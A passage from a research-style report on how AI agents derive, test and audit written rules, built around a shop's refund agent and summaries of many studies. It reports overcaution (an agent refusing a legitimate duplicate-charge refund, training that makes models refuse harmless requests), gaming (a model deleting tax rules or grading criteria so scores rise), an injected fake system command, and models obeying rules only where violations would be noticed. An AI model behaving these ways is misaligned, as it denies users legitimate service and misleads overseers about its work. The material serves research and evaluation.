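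Their remedy is to update the memory a few entries at a time instead of rewriting all of it. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it as helpful and how often as harmful. After a task, one model call works out what the agent should learn, and another turns this into a few new entries or corrections. Ordinary code merges these into the memory and leaves all other entries exactly as they were. From time to time, a program compares the entries' embeddings and removes near copies.

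On the same set of apps, the agent averaged 42.4% without memory, 51.9% with the system that rewrites everything, and 59.5% with small updates. The last figure includes a head start on training tasks. Without it, the agent scored 56.1%, still 4.2 points higher than with rewriting. Part of the gain may come from the separate reflection step.

Small updates preserve bad rules just as well as good ones. On a financial document labeling task, the agent scored 70.7% without memory, 76.7% when it learned from the correct answers, and 67.3% when it had to judge its own work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method depends on reliable feedback. The counters don't fix this, because the agent itself decides what counts as helpful.

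For the kettle, a small update would add the exception for damaged goods to rule 12 and leave the other rules alone. Removing near copies is risky. "Refund within 30 days" and "refund within 60 days" differ by one number and probably have very similar embeddings, so the program might delete one as a duplicate when they are the normal limit and the Christmas limit. Before deleting anything, the program should compare the typed fields and report a conflict to the manager if the limits differ.

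## Testing whether rules reach too far or fail when wording changes

In August, the agent accepts an expired gift voucher, and the shop adds a rule to check a voucher's expiry date before paying it out. A model later tidies the rule set and merges this rule with rule 12. The merged rule is "Check the date before any payment, and pay only within 30 days." It correctly handles the late returns that led to rule 12. Then the shop discovers that it charged a customer twice for the same order, and the agent refuses to return the second payment because it is 45 days old.

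A rule overgeneralizes when it applies to cases where it gives the wrong result. Rereading the rule often doesn't reveal this, because the sentence sounds sensible, so the shop has to try the rule on cases.

### How merging widens a rule

*MetaReflection* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 turn its self-critiques into a list of general instructions, and described early on how merging those instructions can go wrong. In its example, one instruction is to include a person's profession when searching Wikipedia for that person. When a later critique recommends including the release date when searching for a film, the model may add a second instruction, or it may merge the two into advice to search for any "specific entities" with keywords about their characteristics. The merged advice may be too vague for a weaker model to apply, even to people. The example doesn't show how often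 this happens.

Their method tests each new list before keeping it:

1. The agent attempts four training tasks with the current list.
2. The model writes a critique of each failure.
3. The model uses the critiques to extend or merge the instructions.
4. The agent tries the new list on the same four tasks and on five randomly chosen validation tasks.
5. If the new list does no better than the old one, the program restores the old one.

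The loop makes up to three attempts per batch. With the final lists, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 90.2% at finding security faults in cloud configuration files, and from 19.6% to 35.0% at answering questions by searching Wikipedia. The Wikipedia test had only 80 questions. Gupta and colleagues also kept only questions that the agent first failed and then got right after reflecting, so the gain on ordinary questions may be smaller.

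Some of the useful instructions were narrow, so making rules more general doesn't necessarily improve a rule set. One instruction names the setting that shows whether a configuration file locks a container registry (a store for software packages), and accuracy on that check rose from 53% to 97%.

Five new tasks are too few to catch most overgeneralized rules. If a merged rule worsens results on one in ten of the other tasks, the chance that none of the five validation tasks is affected is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the small validation sample makes learning unstable.

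In the study where GPT-5.4 kept rewriting its lessons, Zhang and colleagues also describe a memory from simulated science experiments that recommends a lighter, a fire source or an oven for tasks that change a substance's state, even though freezing water is also such a task. *STRATA* (2026) reports that, in the same simulator, an agent without memory could solve a task about finding living things. An agent with memory retrieved the steps for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed them exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. The remedy was to link opposite goals in the memory so that the agent also gets a warning. When a program placed these links, the overall simulator score rose from 78.7 to 96.7.

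An agent can also overgeneralize from a single note. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that turn a one-time request into a standing rule. For example, if a colleague approves one late refund as a favor, the agent might note that this colleague allows late refunds. The paper suggests recording the task, the occasion and who gave permission. Its experiments were designed to provoke the error, so they don't show how common it is in practice.

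### Three groups of test cases

A scope test needs cases where the rule should apply, near misses where it should not, and known exceptions. A near miss shares words or tools with the rule's usual cases but falls outside its purpose. A known exception meets the rule's condition, but the shop has decided to treat it differently. For the merged rule, the test might look like this:

| Group | Case | Right outcome | Outcome under the merged rule |
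|---|---|---|---|
| Should apply | undamaged lamp, day 35 | refuse | refuse |
| Should apply | undamaged lamp, day 12 | pay | pay |
| Near miss | double charge, day 45 | pay | refuse |
| Near miss | postage for a return accepted on day 28, claimed on day 33 | pay | refuse |
| Known exception | mirror that arrived damaged, day 44 | pay | refuse |

The rule passes the first group and fails the near misses. It also fails the exception, because merging removed the clause about damaged goods.

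The shop should count errors separately for each group. Suppose it tests the rule on 100 old payments: 92 ordinary returns, six other payments and two refunds for damaged goods. The rule could score 92% overall by getting only the ordinary returns right.

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers doctors' questions about cancer trials and turns corrections into small programs it reuses for later questions. After simulated corrections to 299 questions, its F1 score on 1,201 new ones rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. On 17 questions about one class of drugs, however, the score fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule from a neighboring type of question. Those 17 questions make up 1.4% of the test, so the drop lowered the overall score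 by only about 1.3 points. It was visible because the researchers reported results for all 31 types of question separately.

Near misses can also show that an agent misapplies a correct rule. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a customer politely asks an airline for compensation for a cancelled flight. The airline pays only if it cancels less than 72 hours before departure, and it cancelled this flight five days before. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, including 23 of the 31 in which their instructions contained the rule. In another test, a message included a fake system command to issue a travel credit, and no agent paid in 144 attempts. The shop's near misses should therefore include ordinary, polite requests as well as obvious tricks.

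### Rules that become too tight

Models also tighten rules without good reason. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that predicts when a simulated self-driving car will stay in its lane. The rule mispredicted 27 of 198 runs. A program searched for the smallest input changes that would reverse the outcome of such runs, and eight model variants used the results to repair the rule. All eight repaired rules matched all 198 runs.

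This perfect score is weak evidence, because the runs used for the test were also available during the repair. The repaired rules also differed a lot even though they all fit the same runs, so we can't tell from those runs which rule is right. GPT-5 in its thinking mode reduced the rule to two conditions, `ARG1 > 0` or `ARG2 > 3`, where each ARG is an input such as speed. Other models added limits, such as changing `0 < ARG1` to `0 < ARG1 < 8`, although nothing in the description of the car's operating conditions supported an upper limit.

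The paper's definition of an error may even favor narrowing a rule, because a rule that doesn't apply to a run gives no verdict on it and so can't be inconsistent with it. A narrower rule therefore has fewer chances to be wrong, and a rule that applied to no runs would never be wrong.

A model could explain its repair well and still repair the rule badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the top score of 1.0 for explaining its changes, but only 0.2 for keeping them within the given operating conditions and 0.0 for keeping them small. GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9 on the same three measures. Each model repaired only one rule, so these scores are not enough to rank the models.

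For the refund agent, an unjustified tightening might be a rule that refunds only customers with a single order. This rule would have prevented the loss on order 4471, and it would pass a test on late returns. The error shows up only if the first group of test cases includes on-time returns from customers with two orders.

### When a model approves its own rule changes

Teams may want a model to review each change so that people don't have to read every edit. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* on several months of running such a process for contract review, compliance and code quality. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the agent's instructions, and a third approves or rejects it. All three come from the same model family. Ordinary code checks the draft, applies it, reruns the tests and restores the old version if the pass rate falls.

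In about 50 rounds, the fixed checks intervened 13 times:

| Reason | Times |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder had replaced the grading criteria | 1 |
| The agent passed a test case that nobody could pass honestly | 1 |

The approving model accepted all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, but rerunning the tests caught them all. The model judged the text of each change, which does not show how the agent will behave once the change is made.

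The placeholder case shows why the checks that take less compute are also useful. After a model deleted the grading criteria, the grader's answers no longer contained scores, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for each missing score. These placeholders happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original grades were, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. Rerunning the tests alone would therefore have made the broken version look better. Checking that the instructions still produce answers in the required format can catch this problem.

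Not all 13 interventions prevented harm. The two changes with too many examples may have followed the drafting model's own instructions, which allowed three new examples per round, while the program allowed only one. Wahi also had no comparison group, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. In the largest, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 cases the models never saw, which suggests those changes generalized.

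Fixed checks are unreliable when the answers they compare against are wrong. A data error had marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant, so the agent lost points whenever it correctly objected to them. The model that drafted rule changes then removed the tax rules, and the score went up. The shop could lose rule 12 in the same way if its test set included late refunds made as favors and recorded them as correct.

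### What a flip rate measures

A rule can have the right scope and still fail when the wording changes. The flip rate is the share of cases whose outcome changes after a rewording that preserves the meaning.

Suppose the shop writes every test request in five ways, and the agent is right 90% of the time with each wording. If the errors are independent, the share of cases it gets right in all five wordings is

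0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

So the agent gets only 59% of cases right in every wording. In practice, errors are usually correlated, because a difficult case tends to stay difficult when reworded. The table compares three ways to reach the same 90% accuracy. A case counts as a flip if the agent gets some of its wordings right and others wrong.

| How the errors fall | Right in all five wordings | Flip rate | Right by majority vote |
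|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 59% | 41% | 99% |
| 8% of cases always wrong, the rest occasionally | 82% | 10% | 92% |
| The same 10% of cases always wrong | 90% | 0% | 90% |

In the middle row, the agent has to be right about 97.8% of the time on the other 92% of cases, since 0.92 × 0.978 ≈ 0.90. It gets about 82% of all cases right in all five wordings, since 0.92 × 0.978⁵ ≈ 0.82.

If the errors are the same under every wording, the flip rate is zero even though one case in ten is wrong, so the shop has to report accuracy as well. Voting over several wordings doesn't help in this case, though it helps a lot when errors are independent.

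Some outcomes change even when the wording stays the same. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had models decide which of two answers a written principle favors. When the same model applied the same principle again, it chose the same answer only 80.5% of the time. Two different models agreed 72.2% of the time. Without rerunning the original text for comparison, the shop would blame the new wording for random changes.

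### Rewording the critique

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model would write the same rule if the critique were worded differently. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) comes closest. It gave models feedback on their answers to multiple-choice questions in three phrasings with the same meaning. One small model, SmolLM3-3B, adopted every answer the feedback suggested, right or wrong, regardless of the phrasing.

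The apparent source of the feedback affected some models more than others. Gemma3-4B abandoned correct answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the feedback mentioned an expert or textbook that disagreed than when it mentioned a user's doubts. For Qwen3-4B, the difference was close to zero. The study tested revised answers rather than written rules, but a critique that begins "The auditor found" might also lead to a different rule from one that begins "I think", even if both describe the same mistake.

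For symbolic rules, closer evidence comes from mathematics. In autoformalization, a model translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language such as Lean, which a program can check. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) reworded both theorems and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share of fully correct translations ranged from 17.2% to 22.5%, depending on the style of the text. No style was best for every model. One style raised a much smaller model's share from 1.2% to 12.7% but lowered another's from 21.3% to 17.6%.

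Failures caused by rewording are less dangerous if a program can detect them. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) tested seven models and found that most of their sensitivity to paraphrasing came from output that didn't compile, not from changes in mathematical meaning. An earlier test of two models, *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), found both kinds of failure. A program would reject a refund rule with a missing field but accept one that counts the 30 days from delivery when the critique meant from purchase.

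The shop can run the missing experiment on its own rules. It could word the correct lesson from order 4471 in five different ways, have the model fill in a rule record for each, and use a program to compare the fields.

### Rewording the rule

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested what happens when a rule's wording changes but the case stays the same. Language models judged whether traces of agents at work were safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers then changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three people confirmed that each new version kept the same scope, exceptions and strictness.

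Weng and colleagues also ran the original policy several times and subtracted the changes between those runs:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate between identical runs

A negative number means that rewording caused fewer changes than rerunning the same text.

| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Excess: sentence structure | Excess: synonyms | Excess: exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
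| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

Moving the exceptions caused the most flips for three of the four small judges. Since the trouble with the kettle, rule 12 has an exception for damaged goods, which the shop could write in either of these ways:

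> Refuse refunds after 30 days, unless the item arrived damaged.

> If the item arrived damaged, the 30-day limit does not apply. Otherwise, refuse refunds after 30 days.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge, showed no excess flips, but its verdict still changed in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs. With a model like this, repeating each test may help the shop more than refining the rule's wording.

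The judges' verdicts did depend on the policy's content. When Weng and colleagues made a strict policy lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. In their figures, real changes to the policy had several times as much effect as mere rewording, although they argue that the two effects are comparable.

Results for one policy may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording of the four small judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under a second one. The experiment also covers only judges that read finished traces, so an agent that has to act on a reworded rule may change its decisions more or less often than these judges did.

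### Rewording the customer's request

Customers won't phrase requests exactly as the shop's test cases do. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 instructions, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words, and wrote nine variants of each. Three were rephrasings, three added a harmless extra instruction, and three changed the task or a number in it. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models tested, followed 95.9% of the original instructions. It followed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, and all ten versions in 78.4%.

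If the errors were independent and every version were equally hard, these figures would be 0.959⁴ ≈ 85% and 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66%. The real figures are higher, so GPT-5's errors were correlated. Its ten versions produced about as many failures as six independent versions would have.

Small changes to a number can also cause failures. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made the small model Qwen3-8B fail in many cases. The shop should therefore rerun all its tests when it changes 30 days to 60 for Christmas.

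Average scores can hide changes in individual answers. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues rewrote doctors' questions with brand names, abbreviations or lower-case letters, the share of exactly correct answers changed by between −0.3 and +1.3 points. Typing errors lowered it by 5.9 points. But if a new wording corrects 20 answers and makes 20 others wrong, the average stays the same while 40 customers get a different result, so the shop has to compare the outcomes case by case.

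Neither experiment tests whether a *stored* rule still applies after someone rewords the request, because Dong and colleagues put the requirement in the request itself. At the shop, rule 12 should apply equally to all of these:

- "I'd like to return the toaster."
- "The toaster isn't for me. Can I have my money back?"
- "Please reverse the charge for the toaster."

If rule 12 is always in the agent's prompt, the agent only has to recognize these as refund requests. If the harness selects rules by how similar they are to the customer's message, it may not find rule 12 for the third request.

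### Why fixed fields do not remove the problem

To match rules by their fields, RIMRULE first has a model describe the new question and the available tools in the same vocabulary as the stored rules. A program then removes rules for unavailable tools and ranks the rest by how similar their fields are to the question's.

Gao and colleagues compared searching by fields with searching the rules' full sentences. On the random ToolHop sample, the agent was right 31.1% of the time with fields and 29.4% with full sentences, a difference of about one question out of 70. On BFCL, the scores were 56.6% and 54.1%, or about four questions out of 175. Fields may be slightly better, but the comparison used the questions in their original wording, so it doesn't test whether fields help when the wording changes.

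The program compares only fields, but a model fills in those fields from the customer's message, so the wording can still change the outcome at that step. For "Please reverse the charge for the toaster", the model might write `action: refund` or `action: cancel_payment`. If it writes `cancel_payment`, the program finds no match for rule 12 and reports no error.

That is still an improvement, because the shop can test the translation separately. It can have the model translate five wordings of each request and have a program count how often the fields differ, without paying or refusing anyone. Fields such as `days_since_purchase` don't need this test, because the harness can calculate them from the order database, whatever the customer writes. `item_condition` needs the most testing, because the model has to infer it from messages such as "it came in pieces", "it won't switch on" and "it fell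 off the counter".

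## Auditing and editing written rules compared with norms learned in training

In September, the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. The work this takes depends on where the limit is recorded. It may exist only in the model's weights, as a habit learned from examples, or it may be a sentence in the prompt, a line of code, or a rule that the shop uses to train the model.

### One change in four arrangements

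| Where the limit is | What an auditor can inspect | What it takes to change 30 days to 14 | How far the change spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the weights | Training examples, past decisions and the model's own account of its policy | New examples, another round of training and new tests | Unknown until someone tests it |
| In the prompt | The sentence, and whether the agent had it | Changing one number | Possibly to other decisions under the same prompt |
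| In code | The function and its log | Changing one number | Only to payments that the function checks |
| In a rule used for training | The rule and the rewards, but not what the model learned from them | Changing one number, then scoring answers and training again | Unknown until someone tests it |

Suppose the shop had trained its agent on thousands of old refund decisions and never written down a limit. The decisions from days 15 to 30 now show the wrong outcome, so someone has to correct them and retrain the model. An auditor can read the examples but can't find the number 30 anywhere in the model.

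A limit in the prompt takes seconds to change, and the new one applies to the next customer, but the agent may not follow it. In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues put 10 or 12 principles in the prompts of three models and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers on each principle. Depending on the model and the constitution, 4% to 47% of the ratings showed a violation. A round of self-critique and revision lowered this to between 2% and 13%. The principles were deliberately unusual (one was to use gentle humor) and the models are old, so a current model would probably follow a 14-day limit much more reliably.

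If the limit is in code, the manager changes the number in `may_refund` and reruns the function on last year's refunds. The manager also has to update the copy of the limit in the prompt. In *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, a position paper without experiments, Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026) argue for adapting agents in general by editing an outside specification that they consult while acting. Hard constraints would block some actions, and softer preferences would guide the choice among the rest.

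A rule used for training is as readable as one in the prompt, but it may have much less effect than its text suggests, and an auditor cannot detect this by reading the rule alone. Bell and colleagues tried to move their principles from the prompt into the weights of GPT-4.1-mini. With no principles in the prompt, the untrained model averaged 1.68 out of 5 for following them, and training on 1,664 revised answers raised this to 4.60. A different training method, which used 1,364 pairs of original and revised answers, raised the untrained model's average only to 1.70.

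Bell and colleagues also noticed that their critique procedure could give worse results with the trained models than with an ordinary model. They suspect the trained models had learned to mention the principles by name, which hid real violations from the self-check.

Training also can't penalize a violation that nobody notices. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a model may therefore learn to follow a rule only where a violation would be noticed. If the shop checks only refunds above $100, a model that ignores the limit on cheaper items earns at least as much reward as one that always follows it, and nobody can tell the two apart from the training record. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often models learn such a habit.

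### Situations without a rule

A customer writes that his parcel contains a stranger's passport. No refund rule covers this, and the shop would never have thought to write one. An agent with good general norms would alert a colleague and avoid repeating the passport details to anyone.

Anthropic argues for learned judgment in its constitution for Claude, quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). It grants that rules are predictable and easy to evaluate, but warns that they "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment "can adapt to novel situations".

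Learned norms can also protect against a bad rule. Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a short constitution and gave the model 500 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model's tone became more combative, but in the answers they inspected, it did not comply with the truly harmful requests. The average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5.

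### Self-critiques that follow older norms

If a norm learned in training is strong enough to stop a model from following a bad written rule, it can also interfere with a good one. Bell and colleagues saw this when they adapted Self-Refine, an early method of repeated feedback and revision, to compare it with their own method. The model was supposed to critique its answers against their unusual constitution, but it sometimes judged them by principles it had probably learned in training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and the results followed the constitution less well. New prompts that tied the critique to the listed principles largely solved the problem.

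Bell and colleagues report this in an appendix and don't say how often it happened. Self-Refine's original prompts were not designed for a constitution, which probably contributed. It is still a concern for anyone who turns critiques into rules, because a rule drafted from such a critique would record the model's old norm instead of the one the shop chose. After the change to 14 days, for example, the agent might criticize its own correct refusal on day 20 as unhelpful and propose a rule to be more flexible. The shop can catch this more easily by requiring each critique to give the number of the rule the agent broke. A program can then set aside any critique that doesn't cite an active rule.

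### Asking a model for its own rules

When a norm exists only in the weights, an auditor can ask the model to describe it. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested how far to trust such descriptions, using four models and 45 kinds of sensitive request:

1. **Ask.** In a fresh conversation, the model answers five questions about one kind of request. They cover what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the phrasing matters, and what its policy is in one sentence.
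2. **Sort.** A judge model assigns the policy to a type. An *absolute* rule has no exceptions. A *conditional* rule has stated exceptions, such as an educational purpose. An *adaptive* rule also depends on how the user frames the request. A policy too vague to test counts as *opaque*.
3. **Test.** The model answers 11,874 benchmark prompts without seeing the policy it stated, and a program compares its behavior with what the policy predicts.

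This produced 47,496 observations. The table's consistency score is the share of scored prompts on which the model behaved as its stated rule predicts, averaged across request types.

| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 32 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.245 |
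| o4-mini | 20 | 9 | 3 | 13 | 0.800 |

DeepSeek's stated rule, for example, was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing. The model then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism and complied with all ten of the original prompts of this kind. Many people would find the post harmless and the stated rule too strict. A low score therefore shows that the rule and the behavior differ, but not which one needs correcting.

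o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest score but would not describe its policy on 13 kinds of request. On hate speech, it replied only that it couldn't share that. If those 13 count as zero, its score falls to 0.568, close to GPT-4.1's.

All four models had the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 kinds of request, or 11%. If each model had assigned its types at random in the proportions shown in the table, all four would have matched on about 2.5. A shop that replaces its model therefore can't assume the new one has the same unwritten norms.

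The scores should be read with caution because they reflect how often a model refuses at least as much as how well it describes itself. All 14,072 violations came from the clearly harmful prompts, for which every type of rule predicts a refusal. A model that refused everything would have scored 1.0 on those prompts whatever rules it had stated. Rewriting the harmful prompts, for instance with misspellings or in another language, cut GPT-4.1's refusals from 67% to 23% and o4-mini's from 94% to 75%, which would lower their scores even if they had described their usual behavior accurately.

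Mittal acknowledges that the questions may also push models to commit more firmly than they otherwise would. DeepSeek-V3.1 was both the judge and one of the audited models, although GPT-4o agreed with 87% of its labels. All four audited models now have successors.

An auditor can still use the five questions to find claims to test. If the refund agent states that it never refunds after 14 days, the manager can search the traces for refunds on day 15 or later.

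### Training the rule and the behavior to agree

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train a model so that its stated rules and its behavior match. Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and worked as follows:

1. The model states a rule for one kind of request, such as requests that involve stereotypes.
2. Separately, it answers a specific request of that kind, without seeing the rule.
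3. Eight judges decide whether the answer follows the rule. All eight are the same small model, with prompts that give them different moral outlooks. Their average verdict is the reward.
4. Training makes high-reward rules, high-reward answers or both more likely.

A single number λ controls what changes:

loss = λ × (behavior loss) + (1 − λ) × (rule loss)

With λ = 0 only the rules change, with λ = 1 only the behavior changes, and with λ = 0.5 both do.

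A second model tested each stated rule by writing new requests that the first model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The first model refused 36% of these requests before training. It refused 92% after training that changed only the rules, 62% after training that changed only its behavior, and 91% after training that changed both.

Changing the behavior had the largest effect on safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model's failure rate fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, or to 3.5% when the rules changed too. But the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 10%. Pres and colleagues call this a small shift, but refusing one ordinary customer in ten would matter to a shop that used the model as an agent. The stated rules may have contributed little to the change in behavior. A comparison version that judged answers without any stated rule did slightly better than 62%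 on the new requests.

A second experiment avoids judges altogether. The model first learned to imitate 100 coins with different hidden biases, and for half of them nobody told it what the bias was. It could produce realistic flips of those coins but couldn't state how often they came up heads. Pres and colleagues then rewarded it for stating a probability p that fit its own flips:

score = [h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

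Here h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. If the model produces 70 heads in 100 flips, the accurate statement p = 0.7 scores −0.61, which is higher than the −0.69 for p = 0.5. On ten coins left out of this training, the fit between stated and actual biases (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An agent trained on old refund decisions has a similar hidden number, the day on which it usually starts refusing. The experiment suggests that a model can learn to report such a number more accurately.

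### When the rule changes to fit the behavior

Training only the rules can make them consistent with a harmful answer without changing the answer. In one published example, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model offered to help despite its rule against promoting discrimination, and it still offered to help after training on the rules alone. Its new rule for that kind of request prohibited suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures. All eight judges now found the answer consistent with the rule, because the rule no longer mentioned discrimination.

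This narrowing probably explains part of the rise from 36% to 92%, since a model that already refuses to give recipes for explosives can easily follow a rule against giving them. The new rule is also more accurate than the old one because it no longer includes refusals the model doesn't make. Pres and colleagues argue that accurate rules can help researchers find behavior that needs correcting. But an auditor has to judge whether the rule is acceptable, because a perfect consistency score doesn't show that.

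Vague rules can also score well. In early versions, the model often gave "be safe" as its principle for every kind of request, which is hard to violate and predicts little. Asking for specific criteria and using several judges reduced the problem, but it persisted with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request. Its answers never tested the part of a rule that requires refusals, so a vague rule scored as well as a precise one.

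The shop's returns policy sets the 14-day limit, so the shop should keep the rule fixed and train only the agent's behavior. If it trained the rule instead, and the agent still refunded most customers until day 30, the agent would learn to state a 30-day limit and would be scored as fully consistent.

### A constitution with adjustable weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) split the single reward of ordinary preference training into named parts. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. Each item has a definition, a scoring scale, notes for the grader and the passage of the constitution it came from.

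Their experiments used 89 of the items, mainly those on which answers differed. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum:

reward = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₈₉s₈₉

Each s is the answer's score on one item and each β is that item's weight. The researchers got the starting weights by having each model rank answers under the full constitution. To change a model's behavior, they changed one or a few weights, picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set for each prompt, and trained the model on those answers.

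Suppose one answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, and a more cautious one scores 1 and 0. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and −1.5 on harm, the rewards are 0 and 1, so the model trains on the cautious answer. If the weight on helpfulness rises to 2, the rewards become 3 and 2, and the model trains on the riskier answer.

Gaebler and colleagues tested such changes on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

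- **Political lean.** Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the one on liberal arguments moved all three models to the right. The shift also appeared on seven topics, including abortion and guns, that were not in the training data.
- **Helpfulness.** A higher weight made the models more helpful and also more harmful. The weight lets a developer choose a balance but doesn't remove the conflict.
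- **Flattery.** Each model rated the same text after a user said they liked it or disliked it. Penalizing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings but didn't eliminate it.

The flattery test also produced the best example of an audit. The weights fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, even though Gemma was given the constitution, which discourages it. The error appeared as a positive weight on a named item, so the researchers could see it and reverse it. It would have been hard to spot in an ordinary reward model.

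Named items also limited what the reward could learn from biased data. When the researchers altered preference labels to favor stereotypical jobs for men and women, models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the item-based reward picked up very little. One of its items measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but none measures whether a job fits the stereotype for either.

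The changes mostly affected only the intended behavior. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness. But raising the weight on helpfulness made some models' answers more liberal, especially Gemma's when its political weights were strongly conservative. Scores for general knowledge and instruction following stayed roughly stable, though some trained models scored lower than the untrained ones.

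This makes the reward easy to audit and edit, but not the finished model. Each new set of weights requires another training run, and Gaebler and colleagues published 445 trained variants. Changing the weights can't change a limit from 30 days to 14, because a weight only determines how much a criterion counts. To change the limit, the shop would have to reword the criterion, rescore all the candidate answers and retrain.

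### Side effects outside the target

Other research gives reason to doubt that changes to a model's weights usually affect only the behavior being trained. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that training a model to take one narrow political stance can give it a broad ideology. It also describes earlier work in which training on insecure code led to broad misbehavior. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) summarizes another experiment, in which training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it were in the 19th century in other contexts too.

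Side effects like these are hard to find because nobody knows what to look for. Gaebler and colleagues measured a few behaviors they thought might change. *AuditBench* (2026) made a more open-ended comparison of three retrained models with the original and found that the retrained models sometimes invented facts and wandered off topic. The paper cautions that its checks could have missed subtler changes.

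A change to the weights can also fail to reach related facts. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, studied methods that edit single facts in a model's weights. After an edit to who the US president is, for example, a model may still name the previous president's wife as First Lady. With one common method, Llama 3 8B answered correctly on only 18.6% of questions about facts that should have followed from the edit. When a system used logical rules to find those related facts and edited them too, the share rose to 58.7%. The study tested facts rather than norms, but an agent that has learned "14 days" might similarly keep telling customers that their return labels are valid for 30 days.

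Changing a prompt can also have wide effects. Simpson and colleagues found that adding an instruction about exemptions caused new errors. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), revising a coding agent's written guidance with ten artificial test problems per round changed the agent's behavior on a much larger set of unrelated problems, and the effect did not carry over to other models. The advantage of a prompt is that the shop can restore the old text in seconds and rerun its tests the same day.

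### Deleting a rule to test its effect

The shop can test whether rule 12 makes a difference by deleting it, running the same cases again and comparing the results. Provenance records are not enough to establish this.

Suppose the shop runs 200 old return requests in its test system. With the rule, the agent makes 8 refunds that break the limit (4%), and without the rule it makes 12 (6%). The rule seems to prevent a third of the violations, but the standard error of the difference is

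√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 200) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −2.3 to +6.3 points. If the rule had no effect at all, a difference of at least this size would still occur in about 36% of such tests.

Comparing the results case by case doesn't help enough. At best, the 8 violations all recur without the rule and 4 new ones appear. Even then, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

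The result doesn't show that the rule is useless either, since the interval includes a benefit of six fewer violations per 100 cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 4% and 6%, the shop would need about 1,860 cases with the rule and 1,860 without it.

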